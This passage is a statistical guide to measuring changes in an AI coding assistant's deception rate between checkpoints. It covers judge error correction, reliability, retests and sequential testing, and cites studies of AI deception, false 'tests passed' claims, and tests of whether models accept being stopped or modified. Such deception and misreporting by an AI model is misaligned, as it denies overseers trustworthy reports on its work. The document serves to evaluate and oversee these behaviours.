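If the assistant's true rate stays at 0.5% but the judge's false-positive rate drifts from 1% to 1.5%, the observed rate rises to 1.94%, slightly more than a real doubling would produce. With 13,000 samples per checkpoint, the developer's test would show a change 87% of the time. A drift in sensitivity matters much less, since a fall from 90% to 80% lowers the observed rate by only 0.05 percentage points.

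The most obvious cause of drift is a change to the judge. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool's judges, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team spent time establishing that the product had not got worse. Smaller edits can also shift the balance of errors while overall accuracy barely changes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), adding detail and examples to the judge's instructions left accuracy at 96% to 97% but lowered the study's measure of leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%.

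Freezing the judge does not guarantee constant error rates, because the new checkpoint may write differently. Suppose it writes longer progress reports that list every step. Each extra statement gives the judge another chance to mistake an honest report for a false one. In general, if each checkpoint has its own error rates, the observed change is wrong by

$$\left[f_2(1-p_2)-(1-s_2)p_2\right]-\left[f_1(1-p_1)-(1-s_1)p_1\right]$$

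Each bracket is the false flags minus the missed cases, as a share of all responses. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) derives this and tests it on questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. Six models answered under different follow-up prompts, and an automatic scorer labelled whether each answer made an unsupported claim. The scorer did well overall on 288 responses, with an F1 score (a summary of missed cases and false flags) of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another.

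Crayton then compared the scorer's labels with those of a separate language model on 300 matched cases. With the scorer's labels, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. With the reference labels, the rise was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Two other comparisons kept the same direction under both sets of labels. This evidence is limited because the reference labels came from a model rather than people, and the differences in false-positive rate were not statistically significant with 48 responses per prompt. Crayton compared prompts rather than checkpoints, but the formula applies to both.

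A judge's errors also depend on how it compares with the model it scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, because the two tended to make the same mistakes. They understated the accuracy of stronger models. If a developer keeps the same judge while the checkpoints improve, the judge could therefore go from overstating accuracy to understating it. The finding concerns correct answers rather than honesty, but a judge that misunderstands a task in the same way as the assistant may likewise accept a false claim that the task is done.

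### Correcting for the judge's errors

Solving the formula for the observed rate gives the true one:

$$\hat p=\frac{\hat q-\hat f}{\hat s-\hat f}$$

For the coding assistant, the correction gives (1.445% − 1%) / 0.89 = 0.5%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models, using a calibration set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled.

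The correction removes the bias but can't recover the lost power. If the developer knows $s$ and $f$ exactly, it divides both the observed change and its standard error by 0.89, so the test gives the same result as before. If the developer has to estimate them, the variance grows:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-p)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{n_0}+p^2\frac{s(1-s)}{n_1}\right]$$

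Here $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of honest and deceptive responses in the calibration set. With 100 deceptive responses, uncertainty about sensitivity adds a standard error of only 0.02 points to the corrected rate. With 1,000 honest responses, uncertainty about the false-positive rate adds 0.35 points. If the developer calibrates the judge separately on each checkpoint, calibration error alone gives the estimated change between checkpoints a standard error of at least 0.5 points, as large as the change itself.

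Using one calibration for both checkpoints nearly eliminates that uncertainty, but it assumes that the judge treats both alike. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the error can be when this assumption is false. On a set of biology questions, the language model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw labels made it look 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models with shared error rates put Gemma 3 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Separate error rates brought the estimated difference close to zero, with an interval more than 100 points wide. This judge was very poor, with $s-f$ of only 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5, but wrongly assuming equal treatment causes errors with good judges too. Fiedler recommends reporting $s-f$ for each model, and the difference between the two,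 with intervals.

Two methods from 2026 build the uncertainty about the judge into the analysis. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit:

1. People label a small set of responses, and the developer estimates $s$ and $f$ from it.
2. The developer converts the limit into the rate that the judge would report if the model were exactly at the limit.
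3. The developer lowers that threshold by a margin that covers sampling noise and the uncertainty in both error rates.
4. The model passes if the judge's observed rate on a much larger set is below the lowered threshold.

In simulations and on public datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, the method passed unsafe models no more often than the 5% it allowed. With a good judge, it also passed safe models more often than a test that used the human labels alone. The main simulation used a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. If only 0.5% of responses are deceptive, a set of 100 has about a 61% chance of containing none, and the developer then can't estimate sensitivity. Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures.

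Their formula also shows that the judge needs a very low false-positive rate to help when deception is rare. Suppose the developer wants to show that the assistant's deception rate is below 1% when it is really 0.5%. The judge's false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.22% for this method to beat human labels alone. A judge with a false-positive rate of 1% makes the test worse, because a sample of human labels measures a deception rate of 0.5% more precisely than a false-positive rate of 1%.

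*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates $p$, $s$ and $f$ together. It finds the values that make the combined human and judge labels most probable, but restricts $s$ and $f$ to 75% intervals calculated from the human labels. These limits keep the estimated error rates plausible when human labels are scarce. On data about toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as prediction-powered inference, which uses the judge's labels to adjust the human-labelled average without modelling the judge's error rates. A version that grouped responses by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%.

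The intervals can also introduce bias by excluding the true value. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, an error in the assumed false-positive rate matters far more than one in sensitivity. At a deception rate of 0.5%, it matters 199 times as much per percentage point. If the judge wrongly flags 2 of 200 honest responses, the 75% interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.6% to 2.5%, which is too wide to help much in detecting a change of half a percentage point.

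The same paper gives a limit on what any number of judge labels can add. For prediction-powered inference and for their own method without the intervals, the largest possible reduction in variance, compared with using the human labels alone, is

$$\rho^2=\frac{(s-f)^2\,p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

For the coding assistant's judge this is 28%, so 500 human labels plus unlimited judge labels are equivalent to about 690 human labels. If the judge's false-positive rate were 0.1%, the same labels would be equivalent to about 1,900. These methods assume that people label a random sample of responses, and a developer who can choose which responses people read can do much better.

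### How much depends on which judge is used

Messing measured how far a safety score depends on the choice of judge. The data came from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give unsafe replies. Three judges scored 141 replies from four models, using several wordings of the judging instructions. The variance of the average score divided up as follows:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
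| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences among replies within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular replies | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the instructions | 12.4% |

Each remaining source accounted for less than 5%. The three sources that involve the judge together accounted for 73%, and their share stayed between 68% and 83% when any one judge was dropped. About 94% of the replies were safe, and most of the disagreement was about the few borderline cases. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

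Those percentages apply to a single score meant to hold for other judges too. They overstate the error in a comparison when one frozen judge scores both checkpoints. If that judge is generally strict, it is strict with both, so most of the 43.8% cancels in the difference. The effect of the instructions on its scores also largely cancels if the instructions stay the same.

Disagreement over particular replies cancels less reliably, because the two checkpoints write different replies to the same prompt. Scoring errors unrelated to the checkpoint average out over many replies, but errors caused by one checkpoint's style do not. Messing's analysis doesn't isolate this interaction between the tested model and the judge. It also measures only whether judges agree, so a frozen judge could be consistent and still wrong. A developer who can afford a second judge can score both checkpoints with it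 and see whether the change appears again.

### A scoring procedure for comparing checkpoints

The developer can prevent most of these problems with a fixed routine:

1. Freeze the judge before looking at any results. This covers the exact model version, the rubric, the settings and any rule that decides which responses reach the judge.
2. Save every transcript. If the judge or rubric has to change, rescore the old checkpoint's transcripts with the new version and compare only rates from the same version.
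3. Mix the two checkpoints' transcripts together and score them in the same batch.
4. Have people check every flagged response, without knowing which checkpoint wrote it.
5. Have them check a random share of the unflagged responses in the same way.

When Apollo Research adopted a stricter definition of deception, GPT-5's rate on the impossible coding task fell from 57% to 2.1%. With all environments weighted equally, this change alone nearly halved GPT-5's average, a drop almost as large as the gap between o3 and GPT-5. Apollo says both models' averages are lower than those it first published, which suggests that it rescored o3 as well. If it had scored the two models under different definitions, the comparison would have been useless. The new definition also weakened an earlier finding that GPT-5 deceived less often when it recognised a test, because the coding task had a high deception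 rate under the old definition and GPT-5 rarely recognised it as a test.

If the judge runs on another company's servers, the developer may be unable to prevent an upgrade. Rescoring a fixed set of old transcripts alongside each new batch will reveal the upgrade, because the transcripts haven't changed. In a long series of checks, sequential tests can help distinguish drift in the judge from drift in the model.

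Checking every flag by hand reduces the samples needed per checkpoint from 13,000 to 5,190, because it removes the false positives. At 5,190 samples, the judge flags about 75 responses from the old checkpoint and 98 from the new one. Reviewers read all 173 and, if they are accurate, confirm about 23 and 47 of them, respectively. A drift in the false-positive rate then affects only how much people have to read. The ratio of confirmed cases also matches the true ratio, because the judge misses the same share of cases from both checkpoints. Detecting a half-point drift in the false-positive rate directly would instead require reading about 7,750 honest responses from each checkpoint.

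Unflagged responses need checking in case the new checkpoint's false claims are harder to spot. Suppose its underlying rate doubles while the judge's sensitivity to its claims falls from 90% to 45%. The confirmed rate stays at 0.45%, and the doubling disappears. In that case about 0.56% of the unflagged responses are false claims, and a random check of 500 finds at least one 94% of the time. If sensitivity were still 90%, the check would find at least one 40% of the time, so a single missed case is not proof of a problem. The developer can include the missed cases in the estimate:

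$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\left[C+\frac{U}{u}M\right]$$

$C$ is the number of confirmed flags, $U$ the number of unflagged responses, $u$ the number of unflagged responses that people checked, and $M$ the number of false claims they found in those checks. With about 5,100 unflagged responses and 500 checked, each false claim found adds roughly 10 to the estimate, so the estimate is much noisier than the count of confirmed flags.

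Planted cases give a more precise check on sensitivity. The developer takes honest transcripts from the new checkpoint, deletes the test run but leaves the claim that the tests passed, and counts how many of these transcripts the judge flags. MagicSchool's team used 570 invented failures, and its final judges caught all of them. But some judges were tested on only 12 cases, and a perfect score on 12 is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 73.5%. The team also made every failure unambiguous, so the judges' success is little evidence of how well they catch subtle ones. The coding assistant's developer should therefore include some subtle false claims, such as a report that all tests passed when the assistant ran only half of them.

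## Measuring how well the result repeats on an unchanged model

Formulas for the standard error account only for the sources of random variation that someone thought to include. The developer can check them by measuring the same checkpoint twice. The model hasn't changed, so the true difference is zero and any measured difference is noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, about one null test in 20 should detect a change. If many more do, the standard errors are too small.

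### What each kind of retest captures

| What the developer repeats | What changes | What the difference captures |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of stored transcripts | The judge's run | Inconsistent scoring |
| The whole test in one session | The samples | Randomness in the replies |
| The test with new paraphrases | The wording | Sensitivity to wording |
| The test on another day | The date | Unannounced updates to the model or its software |
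| The test on another server | The hardware and software | Differences in how servers run the same model |

All but the first of these draw new replies, so their differences also include random variation in the replies. The developer isolates the server's effect by subtracting variances. If two runs in one session typically differ by 0.2 points and two runs on different servers by 0.3, the servers contribute about $\sqrt{0.3^2-0.2^2}=0.22$ points.

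A retest that only draws fresh samples can miss most of the variation in a result. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20, and estimated the sure amount at which each model was indifferent. For Claude Opus 5, this amount had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens across repeated runs, but showing the options all together instead of one at a time moved it by 1.46 tokens. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four models in this test, but higher figures in its table mean less stability.) The amounts for the other three models barely changed in either case, possibly because these models calculated the gamble's expected value, which doesn't depend on the wording.

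Retests on other days are useful when a provider can replace a model without changing its name. *GardenBench* (2026) sends models the same prompts at the same time every day, and each full run costs less than $50. A difference between days doesn't show whether the model, the software around it or only the sample changed, so the developer needs to know how much two runs on the same day differ.

A model's score can vary with the server it runs on, even when its weights are fixed. When Kaplan ran an unmodified open model on different rented servers, its score on one test varied by up to about 3 percentage points. In one comparison, the difference shrank from 2.8 points to 0.3 after Kaplan excluded replies that took no position on the question, so scoring may explain some of the apparent server effect. Repeatability also depends on how users reach the model. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably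 Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking had a test-retest reliability of 95.9% on WinoGrande, a reasoning benchmark, through the programming interface but only 77.5% through the chatbot.

A retest is still needed when the temperature is set to zero. The model then always picks the most likely next word, but small rounding differences between runs can change which word that is when two are almost equally likely. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adds that a provider may update the model without notice. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) found that some models gave byte-for-byte identical output in 40 repeats, while on other platforms the correlation between repeats was 0.929. It calls this "code-stability" because identical repeats don't show how the model would respond to a paraphrase.

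### Why reliability depends on the differences between checkpoints

The intraclass correlation also measures how well a test distinguishes checkpoints. It is then the share of the variance in measured rates that comes from real differences between the checkpoints:

$$R=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

Suppose a group of checkpoints has an average deception rate of 1%, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points. With 1,000 independent samples per checkpoint, the noise variance is 0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000 and the reliability is 0.39, so more than half of the variation among the measured rates is noise. With 10,000 samples per checkpoint, the reliability rises to 0.86.

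| True standard deviation | 1,000 samples each | 10,000 samples each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 points | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 points | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 points | 0.72 | 0.96 |

The measurement is equally precise throughout each column, and only the size of the real differences between checkpoints varies. A test can therefore have high reliability across models from different companies but low reliability across neighbouring checkpoints of one model.

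To estimate the coefficient, the developer measures each checkpoint $k$ times. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses this version:

$$\text{ICC}(3,1)=\frac{MS_R-MS_E}{MS_R+(k-1)MS_E}$$

$MS_R$ is $k$ times the variance of the checkpoints' average rates. $MS_E$ is the variance left after removing the differences between checkpoints and between rounds. In the example with 1,000 samples and two rounds, the expected value of $MS_R$ is 0.224 and that of $MS_E$ is 0.099, both in squared percentage points, which gives 0.125 / 0.323 = 0.39 again.

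The reliability coefficient is very uncertain when it is estimated from few checkpoints. With six checkpoints measured twice, an estimate of 0.39 has a 95% interval from below zero to 0.88. The developer should report that interval and the number of runs averaged for each measurement, because averaging several runs raises the coefficient. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) reports both the single-run and averaged coefficients, and treats the single-run one as realistic for a system that runs once.

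ICC(3,1) also ignores any shift that affects all checkpoints equally. If a software update between two rounds raises every rate by 0.3 points, the differences between checkpoints stay the same, so the coefficient doesn't fall. But a developer who compares the old checkpoint's rate from before the update with the new checkpoint's rate from after it will see a false rise of 0.3 points. A second version of the coefficient, for absolute agreement, counts such shifts as error. The two versions can give very different results. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), four AI judges scored several models' replies. For safety and relevance, the coefficients were 0.26 to 0.73 for consistency but only 0.12 to 0.28 for absolute agreement.

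Some published coefficients compare tasks rather than models. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports such a coefficient, with values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents. A high value means that an agent succeeds or fails consistently on each task and that the design effect is larger. It doesn't show whether the test can distinguish two models.

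### Why raw agreement misleads when deception is rare

Another way to check repeatability is to label the same responses twice and count how often the labels match. When events are rare, the labels nearly always match. If two sets of labels each flag 1% of responses at random, they agree on about 98% of them (0.99² + 0.01²).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

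$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose each of two labellings flags 100 of 10,000 responses:

| Responses that both flag | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 0.00 |
| 50 | 99.0% | 0.49 |
| 90 | 99.8% | 0.90 |

The whole range from useless to excellent fits within two percentage points of raw agreement.

Kappa also depends on how common deception is. Suppose a judge flags 90% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones, and its errors on two passes are independent. If half of the responses are deceptive, the two passes agree on 90% of them and kappa is 0.80. If 0.5% are deceptive, raw agreement rises to 98%, but the same judge's kappa falls to 0.28. A kappa from a validation set with many deceptive cases therefore won't apply to ordinary traffic, where deception is rare. The developer should report all four counts: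 responses flagged by both passes, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither.

### The smallest change that stands out from the noise

The standard error of measurement (SEM) gives the typical noise in one measured rate:

$$\text{SEM}=\text{SD}_{\text{observed}}\sqrt{1-R}$$

Here $\text{SD}_{\text{observed}}$ is the standard deviation of the measured rates. With 1,000 samples per checkpoint in the example, it is 0.40 points, and the SEM is 0.40 × √0.61, or about 0.31 points. A difference between two measurements contains the noise of both, so the smallest detectable change is

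$$\text{SDC}=1.96\sqrt{2}\times\text{SEM}$$

This comes to 0.87 points with 1,000 samples and 0.28 with 10,000.

An observed difference has to exceed the smallest detectable change (SDC) to count as more than noise at the usual 5% limit. If the true change exactly equals the SDC, the observed difference will fall short about half the time, and the test will miss the change. The minimum detectable change at 80% power uses a multiplier of 2.8 instead of 1.96, which gives about 1.25 points with 1,000 samples, or slightly more after allowing for the extra noise at the new rate.

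The developer can also estimate the SEM directly from null tests, by dividing the standard deviation of the differences by √2. This estimate includes every source of variation that changed between the repeats. If runs on different days give an SEM of 0.2 points and the binomial formula gives 0.1, something besides sampling is also changing the measured rate, and drawing more samples won't remove that extra variation.

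Measuring which checkpoints changed most is harder than measuring which have the highest rates. Suppose the developer applies the same honesty training to 20 versions of the assistant and measures each one before and after. If both rounds have the same spread and the same reliability $R$, and the measured rates before and after have a correlation $r$, the reliability of the changes is

$$R_{\text{change}}=\frac{R-r}{1-r}$$

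Versions that deceived more before training will usually still deceive more afterwards. Subtracting one rate from the other removes these lasting differences but keeps the noise from both rounds. If the true rates before and after training have a correlation of 0.8, with 10,000 samples per measurement $R$ is 0.86, $r$ is 0.69 and the reliability of the changes is 0.56. With 1,000 samples, the reliability of the changes is only 0.11, so a ranking of the versions by improvement would mostly reflect noise.

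The training might also help every version equally. The true changes then don't differ between versions, so their reliability is zero, even though the developer may know the average improvement precisely. Low reliability is therefore a reason not to rank the changes, but it doesn't mean that nothing changed.

### Kaplan's instrument

Kaplan wanted to detect changes in a model's behaviour after further training and to state how precise the measurement was. The main tests measure behaviours other than deception. One measures whether a model turns down power or resources that its task doesn't require, and a second measures whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these two tests has 30 questions, each worded six ways, for a total of 180 prompts. A third test has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, without paraphrases.

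The test used many versions of two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on medical or financial advice. Every version answered every prompt twice. A larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then sorted the replies into categories, only one of which counted as aligned. On self-interest, for example, a reply counted as aligned only if it declined the extra power, so a hedge did not count. To check that the test could detect a real change, Kaplan trained one version of Qwen entirely on subtly harmful medical advice. It gave aligned answers on self-interest 12 percentage points less often than a version trained on correct advice.

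For the null tests, Kaplan compared the two sets of answers from each of 40 versions. On self-interest, the signed differences averaged 0.6 points and a typical difference was about 3 points in either direction, close to what chance would produce with 180 replies in each set. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. It did so in one case on accepting oversight and in none on harmful requests.

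This is good evidence against a serious fault, but it gives only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. Two alarms in 40 tests are compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 17%. The spread of the 40 differences is more informative because it estimates the noise to within about 11%. The developer could therefore compare that spread with the one the formula predicts, as well as counting alarms.

When the scoring model labelled 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. This is strong agreement for these tests, because unaligned answers were common in many of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.94 if 15% of the replies were unaligned, but only 0.24 if 1% were. Kaplan estimates that inconsistent scoring caused 2% to 16% of the variance in comparisons of self-interest, and that the models' own randomness caused 73% to 96%. Adding questions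 would therefore improve precision more than making the scorer more consistent. The estimate for scoring doesn't include mistakes that the scorer makes every time.

Kaplan calculated the smallest change that each comparison would detect with 80% power, resampling whole questions rather than single paraphrases. These are the results for representative comparisons, in percentage points:

| Model | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
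|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning before it answers | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11–15 |
| Qwen, reasoning switched off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 22–23 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 20–21 |

Qwen gave the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time with reasoning on and 85% with it off, while Llama gave it about 63% of the time. Answers vary less as the rate approaches 0% or 100%, which explains much of the difference in precision. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions, and detecting a 5-point change in the noisier cases would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. The reasoning setting also affects whether a change appears at all.

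### What that precision means at a rate of 0.5%

Being able to detect a change of 3 percentage points would be excellent for a behaviour that occurs in 40% of replies. But the coding assistant's base rate is 0.5%, so a rise of that size would take it to about seven times its current level. Kaplan's design gives 360 replies per version, from 30 questions, six paraphrases of each and two samples of each paraphrase. At a rate of 0.5%, a run would contain 1.8 false claims on average, and about 16% of runs would contain none. Even if all 360 replies were independent, the rate would have to reach about 3.4% for the rise to be detectable.

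The developer would need about 480 questions, again with 12 replies each, to detect a doubling to 1%, or 5,760 replies per checkpoint. This assumes a paired comparison, an intraclass correlation of 0.1 among replies to the same question, and a rate that doubles on every question.

Kaplan similarly calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies per model to distinguish a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. Kaplan recommends using questions on which the model's starting score is not near either end of the scale. For the coding assistant, these would be tasks that often provoke false claims. The more precise estimate would then apply to those tasks, not to ordinary use.

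A preliminary version of the instrument included questions on whether the model reports its own errors and failures, and whether it admits when a task is impossible. These questions were the closest match to the developer's problem, but the main experiments did not include them. With only about 25 prompts for each type of behaviour, the preliminary version could detect only large shifts.

### Sampling the same prompts many times

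*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies repeated sampling, in a method called APST, to safety failures, including harmful replies and failures to refuse a harmful request clearly. Broadwater gave four models 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each model first answered every prompt three times at temperature zero, as in an ordinary benchmark, then 100 times at zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

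Repeated sampling reveals prompts that fail only occasionally. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three samples in a row, but less than a 1% chance of passing 100. For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower after repeated sampling.

In a preliminary run with one model, the failure rate was 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Results can vary between repeats even at temperature zero. Broadwater's companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports failures at that setting on prompts that had passed the first few samples. The 5.5% alone doesn't show this variation, because a model that always failed on the same prompts could produce the same rate. A higher temperature doesn't always cause more failures. GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from about 8% at zero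 to 3% at 0.8, and most of its failures at zero were gibberish. A developer who tested that model only at temperature zero could get a repeatable result that didn't apply to a product running at 0.8.

Broadwater's main comparison is less convincing. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B had similar benchmark scores from 3 samples per prompt (0.989 and 0.978) but different failure rates from 100 samples (7.8% and 19.5%). The number of samples can't explain this, because 3 and 100 samples of the same prompts estimate the same average rate. Applying the benchmark's scoring rule to Gemma's 100-sample results gives a score of about 0.88 instead of 0.978, so something else must have differed between the two measurements.

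According to Broadwater, estimates settle after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. That may be enough for failure rates of 5% to 20%, but a prompt with a rate of 0.5% produces no failures in 50 samples about 78% of the time, and the estimate then looks settled at zero. Broadwater also warns that server conditions can make repeated replies correlated, in which case intervals that assume independence are too narrow.

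### How well deception measures have repeated

Few published deception evaluations include a retest. One exception is *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026), which audited GPT-5.5 for deception in 120 simulated conversations. The main run found 82% of the conversations free of deception. Three reruns with the same scenarios but new conversations gave rates from 82% to 87%, and rescoring the original conversations five times gave 81% to 83%.

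The researchers measured rates from 82% to 87% and treat any movement smaller than that range as run-to-run variation. But three runs are too few to show how much the results can vary. With 120 independent conversations, the standard error is about 3.3 points, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest of three runs is 5.7 points. Two runs of an unchanged system would differ by more than 5 points nearly 30% of the time, and only differences above about 9 points would be significant at the 5% level. These figures are somewhat lower when the runs reuse the same scenarios. Deception was also about 36 times as common in this audit as in the coding assistant's ordinary traffic, so the study doesn't show how repeatable the measurement would be at a deception rate of 0.5%.

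### Why a repeatable test can still rank checkpoints badly

If a test is so easy that no checkpoint ever deceives, it gives the same result every time and cannot rank anything. A test with a systematic bias is worse, because the wrong ranking also repeats. Fogliato and colleagues had three judges score the same conversations from three models. The table gives the percentage of conversations that each judge found free of deception:

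| Model tested | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 came first by 18 points when it was the judge, and Opus 4.7 came first by 17 when it judged instead. Repeating the test with the same judge would probably have produced the same ranking.

Similar overall rates can also hide disagreement about individual conversations. On GPT-5.5's conversations, the first two judges' rates were two percentage points apart, but of the 36 conversations that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only 10. They gave the same label to 78% of all conversations, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.30. Opus 4.7 more often flagged small concessions to a persistent user, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged factual errors.

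A ranking that is reliable on one kind of task may not hold on another. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its commitments in 1,000 trials of one game but 61.9% in another. Retesting the model on the first game would confirm that it is honest there, but would not show how it behaves in the second.

Asking a model about its own behaviour can be equally misleading. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), questionnaire results correlated at 0.965 or higher between runs, yet the models' self-descriptions did not match their behaviour. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that most of the 31 retested models answered surveys at least as consistently as people do, but warns that consistent answers need not resemble human ones.

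Fogliato and colleagues advise against treating a difference between systems as decisive if it is smaller than the shift caused by another reasonable choice of judge or test conditions. To apply this to two checkpoints of the coding assistant, the developer can score both with a second judge and run both on a separately written set of tasks. If the order reverses, the original ranking depends on how the test was built, and more samples from that test will only make the developer more confident in that ranking.

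## Testing many checkpoints and watching a deployed model over time

A developer who tests a new checkpoint every month, or scores live traffic every day, risks a false alarm with each comparison. If twelve monthly tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that a model that hasn't changed will appear to change at least once in the year is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%.

### Correcting for twelve comparisons

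The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. Each of the twelve tests then has a limit of 0.42%, which raises the alarm line from 1.96 to 2.87 standard errors. With the fixed-sample formula, the coding assistant's developer would need about 8,200 samples per checkpoint instead of 4,670.

The 46% figure is correct only if the tests are independent, but the developer will probably compare all twelve new checkpoints with the same sample from the old one. If that sample contains unusually few false claims, every new checkpoint looks worse. With equal sample sizes, the shared baseline lowers the chance of at least one false alarm to about 32%. The average number of false alarms is still 0.6 a year, so they tend to occur together. Three checkpoints in a row above the baseline may look like independent confirmation of a rise when all three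 results were caused by too few false claims in the one baseline sample.

Dunnett's test, which accounts for the shared baseline, lowers the requirement to about 7,800 samples per checkpoint. Sampling the baseline heavily helps more, because every comparison depends on it. With about 16,300 baseline samples, 6,500 from each new checkpoint are enough even under the Bonferroni correction, and the total number of samples falls by 11%.

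Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never flags fewer checkpoints. The developer sorts the twelve p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. Suppose the three smallest are 0.0030, 0.0044 and 0.0200. Bonferroni compares them all with 0.0042 and flags one checkpoint. Holm flags two, because the second p-value is below 0.0045. But the developer can't sort the p-values until all twelve are available, so the method suits a review of twelve finished checkpoints better than a monthly alarm.

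A developer who checks one comparison several times as samples accumulate can use a group-sequential plan. Testing at an uncorrected 5% threshold at five evenly spaced looks gives a 14% chance of a false alarm. The plan fixes the looks in advance and sets a threshold at each that is stricter than the usual 5% one. In the O'Brien–Fleming version, common in drug trials, the threshold starts at 4.56 standard errors and falls to 2.04 by the fifth look. The developer would need at most about 4,800 samples per checkpoint, only slightly more than without the early looks. If the rate has doubled, the test stops after about 3,800 samples per checkpoint on average.

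### Testing after every sample

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, lets the developer look after every sample. It keeps a running total of how much better one rate explains the data than another. With $k$ events in $n$ samples, an old rate $p_0$ and a suspected new rate $p_1$, the total is

$$L_n=k\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(n-k)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

When the test compares rates of 0.5% and 1%, each false claim adds $\ln 2=0.693$ to a running total and each other sample subtracts 0.00504. The developer raises the alarm when the total reaches $\ln 20$, or about 3.00, which means the data are 20 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one. If the first 1,000 samples contain 10 false claims, the total is 1.94 and sampling continues, but 12 would bring it to 3.34, by which point the alarm has gone off.

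If the true rate is 1%, the total rises by an average of 0.01 × 0.693 − 0.99 × 0.00504 = 0.00194 per sample. Dividing 3.00 by this gives an average wait of about 1,540 samples. The real average is closer to 1,670, because the total moves up in jumps of 0.693 and usually overshoots the line.

Most of the saving compared with 4,670 comes from assuming that the old rate is exactly 0.5%. A fixed-size, one-sided test under the same assumption would need about 1,600 samples for 80% power. The sequential test is more flexible because it detects a rise to 2% within about 400 samples on average and eventually detects every doubling. If nothing has changed, the total keeps falling and the test never ends. The developer can add a lower limit at $\ln 0.2=-1.61$, stop there and conclude that the rate has not doubled. Power is then about 80%, and the test takes on average about 1,200 samples if the rate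 has doubled and a little over 900 if it hasn't changed.

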